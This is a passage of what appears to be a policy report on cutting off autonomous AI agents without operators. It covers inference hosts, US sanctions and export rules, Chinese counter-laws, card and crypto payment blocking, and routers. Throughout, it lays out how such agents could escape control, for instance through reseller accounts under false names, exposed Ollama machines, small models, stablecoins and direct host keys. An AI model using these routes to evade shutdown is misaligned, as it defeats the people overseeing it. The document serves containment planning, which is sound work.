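Agents might still want the biggest models. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on an index of model ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The next-best Chinese open-weight model scored 35. In the week to 8 November, OpenRouter's customers used 4.37 trillion tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

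### Why costly chips make a host easier to pressure

If the police seize a bulletproof host's server, the host rents another the same day and restores the customer's files. But an eight-chip B300 machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, so a host that has bought one can't abandon it in response to every investigation. Anyone able to seize the machine, or to cut its power or network connection, can threaten the host with a serious loss.

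The machine can also be traced. Only a few companies make such chips, and they sell mostly through a limited number of server makers and dealers, who record serial numbers and buyers. Exporters may have had to apply for a licence. The machine draws about 14 kilowatts and needs strong cooling, so it is probably in a data centre whose managers know which tenant has it. Smuggling makes the machine harder to trace, as it did with the shipments to Russia, but the buyer still has to keep it in one place and pay for the electricity.

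A host that pays $127,000 a month for chips also needs steady income, so it must find enough customers to keep the chips in use. That is easier if ordinary businesses are willing to buy from it, but they may leave if the host becomes known for serving dangerous agents. A host that relies on them would therefore have the same reason to act on complaints as any other respectable host.

This reasoning is weaker where a government shields the host. A Russian cloud provider with domestic customers could stay in business after losing every foreign one, and Western police could not seize its chips. But it would still be a conventional company with known managers and premises, and it would obey the Russian government.

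A bulletproof company could also avoid owning chips by copying MaxiDed. It could open accounts with ordinary inference hosts under false names and resell the tokens to customers those hosts had refused. The hosts would see only the reseller's accounts, so in a coordinated cutoff they would have to recognise the agents behind a reseller before they could close its accounts. Closed accounts would be easier to replace than chips, so reselling is the part of the bulletproof business most likely to carry over to large models.

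Smaller models are easier for Russian and offshore hosts to serve. A company with a few gaming graphics cards could serve a 35-billion-parameter model, ignore every complaint, and lose little if the police took the cards. Agents that moved to such a host would keep running, but on a less capable model.

### Machines left open by accident

Some computers serve models to anyone who connects, without requiring an account or payment. Many run Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama has no built-in password check, and some common ways of installing it make the machine reachable from the internet. The owner may not know that strangers can use the machine.

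*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily internet scans for such machines from February 2025 to February 2026. The scans found 152,137 addresses in 157 countries and regions, of which 16,059 responded on the last day. A machine that changed address was counted more than once. China accounted for 29 per cent of observations, the United States for 22 per cent and Germany for 9 per cent.

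The researchers queried each machine only for its models and Ollama version. They sent no prompts, so they did not learn how fast the machines were, and they could not tell whether the owners knew about the exposure. Many owners seem to have stopped maintaining their machines. For each of five security flaws, fewer than 3 per cent of the addresses with an affected version had upgraded by the end of the study.

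Agents could use these machines without passing any of an inference host's customer checks, although this would generally count as unauthorised access. A coordinated cutoff by inference hosts would not affect this supply.

But the supply is poor. The most common model was SmolLM2, the smallest in the table above, and none of the ten most common has more than about eight billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many. The machines are also unreliable, since half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer and about 6 per cent of the population changed from one day to the next. Even if each of the 16,059 could support an agent, those agents would run on weak models and would often have to find new machines.

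The companies that rent out the servers could close off many of them, and Xu and colleagues recommend that these companies warn their customers. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47 per cent of observations. Seven are American or European and together accounted for 30 per cent, while the other three, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, accounted for 17 per cent.

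## Sanctions and trade controls

If a foreign host keeps selling to the agents despite complaints and its own government does not intervene, the United States can still penalise the host as a company. It has several legal instruments for this, but most do not prohibit customers from buying tokens.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Who must obey | Would it stop token purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
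| Entity List | Exports to the listed company | Anyone handling goods or technology under US export rules | No |
| November 2026 chip rule | Advanced chips for data centres that rent heavily to Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data-centre owners | No |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Defence Department contracts | The department and its contractors | Only the department's own |
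| Ban on a foreign technology service | Sales of the service to Americans | The supplier and its resellers | Yes, in the United States |
| Blocking sanctions | Almost all dealings with the target | US persons | Yes, for US persons |
| Secondary sanctions | Access to the American market and banks | Foreigners who want to keep that access | Often, through fear |

US persons are American citizens and residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone inside the United States.

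### Z.ai and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added ten Zhipu group companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. BIS said in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. It reviews any application for a licence to supply them with a presumption of denial.

The listing does not restrict what Zhipu sells. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, explain that American companies may still deal with a listed company but should treat any transaction with it as a warning sign. The export rules don't in themselves prohibit bank transfers to a listed company, and BIS states elsewhere that a listing does not prohibit purchases from one. After Huawei was listed, BIS (2020) told Americans they could keep importing its phones but would need a licence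 to send one back for repair.

A customer who buys tokens from Z.ai sends it only money and text, so OpenRouter could still offer Z.ai as a host in September 2026, twenty months after the company was listed. A prompt might occasionally contain unpublished engineering data, and sending that to a listed company may count as exporting technology. But Z.ai's foreign customers buy from its Singapore seller, which is not one of the ten listed companies. According to the FAQs, the restrictions don't automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary, unless it acts as a front for deals that the listed company could not make itself.

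BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with a rule covering any company at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS could also list the Singapore seller by name. Malay Mail (2025) reported that BIS listed two other Singapore-based companies in the same round as Zhipu. Either the rule or a listing would make it harder for the seller to get American chips, but Americans could still buy its tokens.

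Zhipu said it had all the core technology it needed and predicted that being on the US trade blacklist would do it little harm, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Its later sales abroad support that prediction, at least for the part of the business that an agent would use.

### The companies Washington has not listed

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. By mid-June 2026 the Trump administration had still not published the listings, because it feared raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters, as cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

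A listing would not have stopped anyone from buying from DeepSeek, but the delay is evidence of how willing the administration is to act against the company. If it was reluctant to restrict exports to DeepSeek, it would presumably be more reluctant to freeze the company's assets, though a serious emergency could change that.

Both governments also use these lists in trade bargaining. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest American suspension to their trade truce. China made matching moves on 9 November. It extended by two months its suspension of a ban on trade and new investment by 11 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its suspension of limits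 on exports with military uses by two months. American officials who wanted to sanction a Chinese host around the turn of the year would have to weigh that against a truce that both sides were about to renegotiate.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American export controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

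Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them at one data centre or a linked group would reach the threshold. That would be enough for about 95 servers running GLM-5.2.

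The rule also applies when a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

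MiniMax rents computing in Singapore, and Z.ai says it generally serves foreign customers from there. If they use American chips above the threshold, the companies renting them the computing will have to apply for a licence or drop them. But the rule concerns the host's supply of computing, so the host does not have to find out who its own customers are. A Chinese host could lose its largest overseas cluster and still serve the agents from a smaller one, or from Huawei chips in China.

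The early effects reported so far are on new models. Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, was already late and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Agents that already run on GLM-5.2 would not need either company's next model.

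BIS has also loosened some chip export controls. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The November rule removed the export-control category for model parameters that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, which had never applied to published parameters.

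### The Pentagon's list and sales through Singapore

The Defence Department keeps a list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. Since June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and in 2027 it will also be barred from buying their products indirectly. A listing damages a company's reputation, but private customers may still buy from it.

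Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reported in July that OpenAI and Google had confirmed to the Financial Times that they still sell advanced AI services to the three groups' Singapore subsidiaries. The sales are legal. The American companies are the sellers here, whereas an agent would be a buyer, but the sales depend on the same separation between a Chinese parent and its Singapore subsidiary that protects Z.ai's seller.

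In October 2026 the United States also ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services. The order does not restrict purchases by anyone else.

### The ban on Kaspersky

A 2019 executive order gave the Commerce Department another power that comes closer to allowing a cutoff. The department can prohibit transactions in information technology and services from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, a category that includes China and Russia.

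In June 2024 the department used this power to ban an entire company's products for the first time. It prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States or to US persons. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September, and Kaspersky closed its American business. Customers could legally keep the software installed, although it became less useful without updates.

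A similar ban on Z.ai's service would force OpenRouter to drop Z.ai as a host. Commerce could perhaps also ban GLM models on American servers, because the Kaspersky decision covered Kaspersky software inside other companies' products. But an agent could still give a foreign billing address and buy from the Singapore seller, which would already have lost its American customers.

### Blocking sanctions

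The Treasury's blocking sanctions go further because they apply to the host's money as well as its sales. They also cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties. If the Treasury blocked Z.ai's parent, the Singapore seller would normally be blocked too, whereas the Entity List does not cover the seller. OpenRouter would have to stop buying from the seller, and American banks would have to freeze any payment to it that reached them.

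In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). In October, the department's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned five smaller Chinese entities, including the venture firm MiraclePlus and a start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The official notice is OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down some kinds of business with the five entities.

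The official entry for one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes all property and prohibits all transactions "except for the importation of goods". If the Treasury used that wording against an inference host, the exception would probably not protect the host's American customers, because hosted inference is a service.

A host might also contest the sanctions by arguing that a model's replies are information. Most American sanctions rest on a 1977 emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict imports of information, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to stop an attempted ban on TikTok. However, the Treasury's rules generally exclude from this exception material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal, and a model generates each reply only when a user requests it.

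The Treasury might prefer to sanction the agents and leave the host alone. It would then have to name a person or an organisation, and a population of agents without an operator may not count as either. OFAC faced a similar problem with Tornado Cash, a program for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, which it sanctioned in 2022. Parts of the program ran on a blockchain, and nobody could change them or switch them off. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block those parts because nobody could own them, so they were not property. OFAC lifted the sanctions the following March. With the agents, OFAC could still list the false names on their accounts, but they could invent others.

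Sanctioning the host also requires a legal ground. For hosts that help criminals, the Treasury has used a 2015 executive order on cyberattacks, which covers anyone who gives the attackers material support. The order could apply to a host that knowingly served agents while they broke into hospitals, but it would be hard to apply to a host whose agents earned money by writing software and paid for their hosting.

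### What foreign companies risk

Secondary sanctions can deter companies that American courts don't reach. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's defence industry. Over the following months many Chinese banks, including large state-owned ones, delayed or refused payments from Russian companies. Some payments later moved to smaller Chinese banks with little American business to lose.

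Inference hosts would probably divide in the same way. Alibaba has American shareholders, customers and data centres, so it would have a strong reason to drop a few suspicious accounts. A small host with Chinese investors and no dollar income would have much less to fear and would be more likely to need the agents' money.

The European Union and Britain also have asset freezes, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to make money available to the target, so European customers could not lawfully pay a listed host. All 27 EU governments must agree to an EU listing. British ministers can act faster by copying an American, EU, Canadian or Australian listing under an urgent procedure introduced in 2022, which gives them an initial 56 days to satisfy the ordinary legal test. The EU also restricts exports to some Chinese companies that it accuses of supplying Russia's military,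 but like the Entity List, those restrictions do not prevent purchases from those companies.

### Sanctioned hosts that changed their names

Western governments have already sanctioned several bulletproof hosts.

| Host | Sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers, Barnaul, Russia | 11 February 2025, by the US, UK and Australia | Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline that week |
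| Stark Industries, a British company run by two Moldovan brothers | 20 May 2025, by the EU | Its business continued under the name the.hosting |
| Aeza Group, St Petersburg | 1 July 2025, by the US | It moved internet addresses to a British company, Hypercore |
| Media Land, St Petersburg | 19 November 2025, by the US, UK and Australia | The US listed its sister company and subsidiaries at the same time |

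The American security company Recorded Future concluded that the EU's sanctions had done little to disrupt Stark's business. Moldovan media had reported the planned sanctions about twelve days before the EU announced them, and Stark began transferring its networks to related companies before the sanctions took effect. By the end of May it had a new brand, and a Dutch company later took over much of its infrastructure.

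Aeza was slower to react. Researchers at Silent Push, another security company, saw Aeza's addresses begin moving to Hypercore's network around 20 July, nearly three weeks after the American sanctions. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, together with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping Aeza. For about four months, Aeza could therefore operate through a company that was not yet on any sanctions list.

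Sanctions may have caused these hosts to lose customers and suppliers without putting them out of business, but nobody has published a good measure of those losses. In the Zservers case, the police did the clearest immediate damage by seizing machines, which they could do because the machines were in the Netherlands.

A company that hosts large models would gain less from renaming itself than Stark did, because its chips are hard to move and investigators could recognise it by its models, prices and login pages. A reseller that owned no chips could copy Stark's approach almost exactly.

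### China's anti-sanctions laws

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021 to counter American sanctions. A Chinese company must tell the ministry within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a company in a third country. The ministry can then forbid anyone to comply with that law. If a company complies anyway and another company loses money as a result, the second company can sue the first in a Chinese court.

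China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. The government can refuse visas to people who help make or carry out measures against China, freeze their assets in China, and prohibit business with them. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, who can sue violators under this law too.

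Article 12 protects Chinese citizens and organisations, so Z.ai probably wouldn't violate it by closing the account of an agent with no operator, even at the FBI's request. Sharing account records would be riskier, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official permission. American officials who want an account closed would therefore do better to request only the closure and pursue the records separately.

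The Chinese government has responded more forcefully when the United States has targeted the companies themselves. On 27 July 2026 the commerce ministry called the threatened sanctions on model makers "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). On 21 October it condemned both the trade-secret sanctions and the ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Both times the ministry promised "all necessary measures" without naming any. In October it also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, where they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

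### When two states give opposite orders

Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Zhipu, according to Malay Mail. If the Treasury blocked Zhipu's parent, Alibaba's and Tencent's American subsidiaries would have to stop dealing with it or risk heavy penalties. If the rest of each group did the same, Zhipu could sue them in China for helping to carry out an American sanction.

European companies have faced conflicting US and EU rules over Iran. In November 2018, soon after the United States restored its sanctions, Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. EU law forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions, but Telekom's parent earned about half its income in the United States. Telekom gave no reason.

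The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without explanation. But if the evidence suggests it was obeying the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. The court also told national judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue would harm it disproportionately. A company in this position therefore has good reason to say little and to have an ordinary commercial reason ready.

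Inference hosts can find such grounds in their own terms of service, so they need not mention a foreign government. This works only while Beijing has given no order. If Chinese officials told Z.ai to keep the account open, its managers in Beijing would almost certainly obey, because they could be detained for refusing, a greater threat to them than an American financial penalty on the company. Alibaba's managers would face the same personal risk, but they would have more reason to argue with the officials first because their company has more American business to lose.

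### How quickly the United States could act

American law lets officials act very quickly once they have decided to, as with the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. BIS can add a company to the Entity List by a majority vote of its committee, and the listing can take effect without prior notice or public comment. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine in force, the Treasury froze the assets of VTB, one of Russia's largest banks.

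The work before such a decision takes much longer. The Treasury spent months preparing sanctions in case Russia invaded. Some of its evidence against Zservers came from a laptop that Canadian police found in 2022, more than two years before the sanctions. The Kaspersky case opened in 2021 and ended in 2024. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip rule and directed its release, so even a trade regulation may need agreement at the top of the government.

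The Treasury could probably block a host serving an agent population within days if it already had good evidence and the president wanted it done. American routers and banks would then have to stop dealing with that host. But routers would send their agents' requests to another host within seconds, so the Treasury would have to sanction every willing host at about the same time. That would mean acting against several of China's largest technology companies to close a few thousand accounts.

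A private warning could work sooner. An American official could give a host the account numbers and say that the Treasury was considering sanctions, and the host could close the accounts the same afternoon. This would work only if sanctions would hurt the host. Sberbank has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022 and still sells its GigaChat models to customers in Russia.

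## Blocking payments and connections at home

A government that can't reach a foreign host can still give orders to companies at home. The agents' money and requests may have to pass through some of those companies on the way to the host.

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu described this kind of control in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). A customer who buys from a foreign website needs local companies, such as a bank to make the payment and a network company to carry the traffic. Those companies have staff and assets in the customer's country, so its government can order them to stop helping. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wanted to keep New Yorkers away from online casinos based abroad. He could not close the casinos, so he got Citibank to block credit card payments to them. Congress put a similar duty on American payment companies in 2006.

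Goldsmith and Wu argue that such control can work without being perfect. A determined gambler could find another way to pay, but most people won't take the trouble. This part of the argument is weaker for agents, which can keep trying different payment routes. But the host also has human customers who will leave if paying becomes difficult. A payment block might therefore work more by putting pressure on the host than by stopping the agents.

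### Who can refuse a card payment

Suppose an agent uses a card to buy $100 of credit from Z.ai's Singapore seller. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how such a payment works. The seller sends the card details to its own bank, which uses a card network, such as Visa, to ask the bank that issued the card whether it will pay. If the issuing bank agrees, it sets the money aside and transfers it later, perhaps within a day. Many sellers also hire a payment processor to handle the technical work.

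| Company | What it can refuse | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that issued the card | One payment, one card, or all payments to a seller or a type of business | Cardholder, amount, seller's bank and country, type of business |
| Card network | Access to the network for a bank that breaks its rules, after fines | Which bank serves which seller |
| Seller's bank | The seller's account | The seller's business and how many customers dispute their payments |
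| Payment processor | Its service to the seller | Much the same as the seller's bank |

None of these companies can tell that the buyer is an agent. If investigators know the card number, the issuing bank can cancel that card without affecting anyone else. If they don't, banks can only refuse everyone's payments to the host. They could not safely block the host's whole business category, as American banks do with gambling, because it would probably also include thousands of ordinary software companies.

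An agent that buys inference through a router such as OpenRouter pays the router, which then pays the host. The issuing bank sees only a payment to an American company, so a block on card payments to Z.ai would not affect the purchase.

### Three banks behind most spam

The best evidence on payment blocking comes from goods advertised in spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of this business that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses, mostly from spam, then visited the sites and picked out those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to a few dozen sales organisations, which paid spammers a commission and processed customers' payments themselves. The researchers then bought goods from these organisations and learned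 from their card issuer which bank had received each payment.

They obtained these details for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks had taken the money. Three banks served over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam. This estimate assumes that each sales organisation used the same bank for all of its shops, which the purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

Other parts of the business were much easier to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and rent space on a bulletproof server for as little as $30 a month. Opening a new seller's account at a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who offered one in under five days. They kept buying for another four months, and only one new bank appeared.

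Levchenko and colleagues doubted that the foreign banks would respond quickly to complaints, partly because the goods might be legal where those banks were. They proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks, using a modest number of test purchases.

Test purchases would work on inference hosts too. An investigator could buy a few dollars of credit from each host and find out which bank received the payment. But hosts would probably have more banks to choose from than the pharmacies that advertised through spam. Few banks wanted those pharmacies as customers, whereas most would be glad to have an inference host, which is a respectable software company.

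### What happened when banks closed the accounts

The *Priceless* study, by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on real closures. Brand owners had begun buying counterfeit goods from the shops and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. The networks passed the complaints to the sellers' banks, which faced fines if they did nothing.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, for about two years. They tried to place 676 orders on Visa cards and succeeded with 429, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account stopped taking payments within 30 days of a complaint.

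The table compares what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from an organisation after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Result of the next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
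| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced a pharmacy to change banks, but it did not make the pharmacy more likely to stop taking payments. The software sellers did much worse. Six accounts out of 16 is a small number, but sellers' messages from the time support the finding. In late November 2011 one organisation told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. A week later the same participant wrote that every such organisation had closed.

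McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the persistence of the complaints. A large software company had complained about all the software sellers and then about each new account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect trouble. Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were also richer and better organised.

Losing an account was expensive even for a seller that found another bank. Banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's income for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account could also lose this money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

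The sellers resisted in several ways. Two software sellers kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products, which worked because only a brand's owner could complain about that brand. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. About 90 per cent of pharmacy payments were categorised correctly when the study began, but about 70 per cent were miscategorised in its last two months. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental company. Several sellers tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, with little success because customers were used to cards.

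Some pharmacies also began to ask new customers for identity documents, hoping to keep out investigators. This drove away real customers, and one person who advertised for such a pharmacy reported that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through. If an inference host began checking identities to protect its bank account, it would help the authorities, because agents with no true identity to give would find it harder to use the host.

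A later study, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016), found a similar effect on another criminal trade, services that knock websites offline for a fee. It concluded that blocking their payments could limit what they did and make accepting payments riskier.

The sellers in all of these studies were breaking the law or the card networks' rules. A card network would need similar grounds to act against an inference host. It could write a rule against knowingly serving uncontrolled agents, or the US government could provide those grounds by banning or sanctioning the host.

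### Civitai loses its card payments

Payment companies have already cut off one large AI service, Civitai, without a government order. On this American site, people share models that generate images and pay to run them with credits called Buzz. Users could make sexual images, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that they had repeatedly made them of people who had not consented.

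Civitai says payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It changed some of its policies that spring, but the changes did not satisfy its card processor. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that users had three days left to buy by card. The processor then left a day early without warning. Civitai said this happened because some payment companies treat generative AI as high-risk, especially where users can make adult images. LA Weekly likewise reported that the processor was uncomfortable with enabling explicit AI content.

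Civitai urged its users to buy credits in bulk or pay for a year while they still could. It planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and American bank transfers a week later, and it expected cards to return in June. Finding a willing processor took much longer. Civitai (2025) announced in October that the number of people buying Buzz had fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53 per cent. Some buyers may have left because of the policy changes, and others may still have been using credits bought in advance.

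Civitai responded by turning Civitai Green, a filtered view of its site, into a separate service without sexual content, where customers could pay by card through the processor Stripe. The main site kept its adult content and its other ways to pay. Civitai's managers also announced plans for software that would let anyone run a similar site, so that no payment company could shut down the whole system. Civitai was still adding features in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026).

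Another image site, Tensor.Art, gave in sooner. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted models that could make pornography or depict real celebrities, and that it attributed the change to pressure from payment processors.

A Chinese host with many Western customers would risk losing perhaps half of them, as Civitai did. It would lose much less revenue by closing a few thousand agents' accounts. But the same block would probably affect agents less than it affected Civitai's users, many of whom would have found cryptocurrency too much trouble. Software that already earned and held cryptocurrency might be able to carry on almost as before.

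### Payments outside Western control

Alipay and WeChat Pay, China's two largest payment apps, can move money between Chinese accounts without Visa, Mastercard or an American bank. Western governments can't readily order the apps to refuse a payment, but the Chinese government can. The apps also tie full accounts to an identity document and usually a bank account. An agent population would have to borrow or steal the documents and accounts, which would give investigators a real person to look for.

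Russia has its own card system, Mir. The United States warned foreign banks about Mir in 2022 and sanctioned its operator in February 2024, and many foreign banks stopped accepting the cards. A Mir card could buy tokens from a Russian cloud but would be of little use with most hosts abroad.

Cryptocurrency suits agents better, because anyone can hold it without a bank's permission. Western governments still have some control over it. Many payments use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to match the value of an ordinary currency. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar stablecoin, USDT, can freeze the coins in any wallet and often does so when police ask. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this. But a host paid in bitcoin still has to pay its staff and electricity bills, so it will probably want to sell the bitcoin through an exchange, and governments can pressure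 exchanges.

### Garantex and its successors

Garantex was a cryptocurrency exchange that mostly served Russians. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it stayed in business. According to Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update Month of August 2025* (2025), OFAC found that it had processed over $100 million in transactions linked to illicit activities since 2019.

On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million of its cryptocurrency. The US Justice Department published charges against two of its executives the next day, and police in India reportedly arrested one of them soon afterwards. According to the American law firm Willkie (2025), Garantex then moved its customers and funds to a successor called Grinex.

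Grinex's advertisements said that its founders had set it up in response to the freeze, according to Digital Money Box's *US Treasury Doubles Down, Hits Crypto Exchange Garantex with Second Sanction*. Grinex and Garantex repaid customers with A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble, and by late June 2025 A7A5 transactions on Grinex had reached $9.3 billion. On 14 August, five months after the seizure, OFAC sanctioned Grinex, three Garantex executives and six associated companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

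What happened to A7A5 itself is less clear. More than $100 billion passed through the coin in its first year, but by July 2026 trading had fallen by 96 per cent, according to Bezeiko's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026). Elliptic, an analysis firm, reported that sanctions had almost choked the coin. Two weeks later, the head of PSB, a Russian state bank that serves the defence industry, boasted of nearly $140 billion in turnover since the coin's launch. Both accounts could be right, although Staunstrup's *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* (2026) concludes otherwise. The bank was counting everything since January 2025, while Elliptic was describing recent activity, so the accounts are compatible if trading was heavy in 2025 and had nearly stopped by the summer of 2026.

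At the start of October 2026, the United States designated A7, the network behind the coin, as a significant transnational criminal organisation. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that the Treasury also proposed banning certain transfers involving the network's agents. Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a ‘significant transnational criminal organization’* (2026) explains that these agents are foreign shell companies and that the ban would apply to American financial institutions. Later in October, KuCoin became the third major exchange that month to restrict its Russian customers, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026).

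In *Episode 4* of a podcast from RUSI, a British defence institute, Elliptic's founder discusses how people use A7A5 to move money from roubles into USDT. The institute summarises the evidence as showing that enforcement can restrict the supply of money in such a network, but that the network adapts quickly. The software counterfeiters suffered most when their opponents pursued every new account, and A7A5 also seems to have declined only after repeated action against the companies around it.

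Even a badly damaged network could handle the agents' spending. The 2,000 agents in the earlier example would spend about $230,000 a day. A7A5 carried at least $270 million a day on average in its first year. If trading fell by 96 per cent, about $11 million a day would remain, nearly 50 times what the agents need. The agents would still have to find a host that accepts the coin, which may be the harder problem.

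### What a router can stop

A router can drop a foreign host from its list within minutes, without knowing which of its customers are agents, but customers may still be able to reach the host without that router. OpenRouter labels hosts for which customers can "bring your own key", meaning the customer opens an account with the host and uses OpenRouter only to pass on requests. In May 2026 this was possible with seven of the nine hosts it listed in China and Singapore. If OpenRouter dropped one of these hosts, an agent with its own key could send requests straight to the host, provided it knew the host's address. It could also use a different router, such as Hugging Face's.

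Closing the agent's account with the router is more precise. It would cut the agent off from every host, American or foreign, that it paid for through the router, without affecting lawful customers. As with an abuse report to a host, investigators would first have to identify the account, and the router would have to watch for new accounts opened by the agent.

Dropping a host is therefore most useful as a threat, or when the router can't tell the agents' accounts from the rest. OpenRouter could threaten to stop sending a host traffic until the host closes certain accounts that customers opened with it directly. The threat would be strongest against a host that gets much of its business from the router. It would work much less well against Alibaba or Tencent, which each have a large market at home.

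### The agent's own server

An agent has to run on a computer before it can send a request, and many agents run on servers rented over the internet from cloud companies. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 63 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2025.

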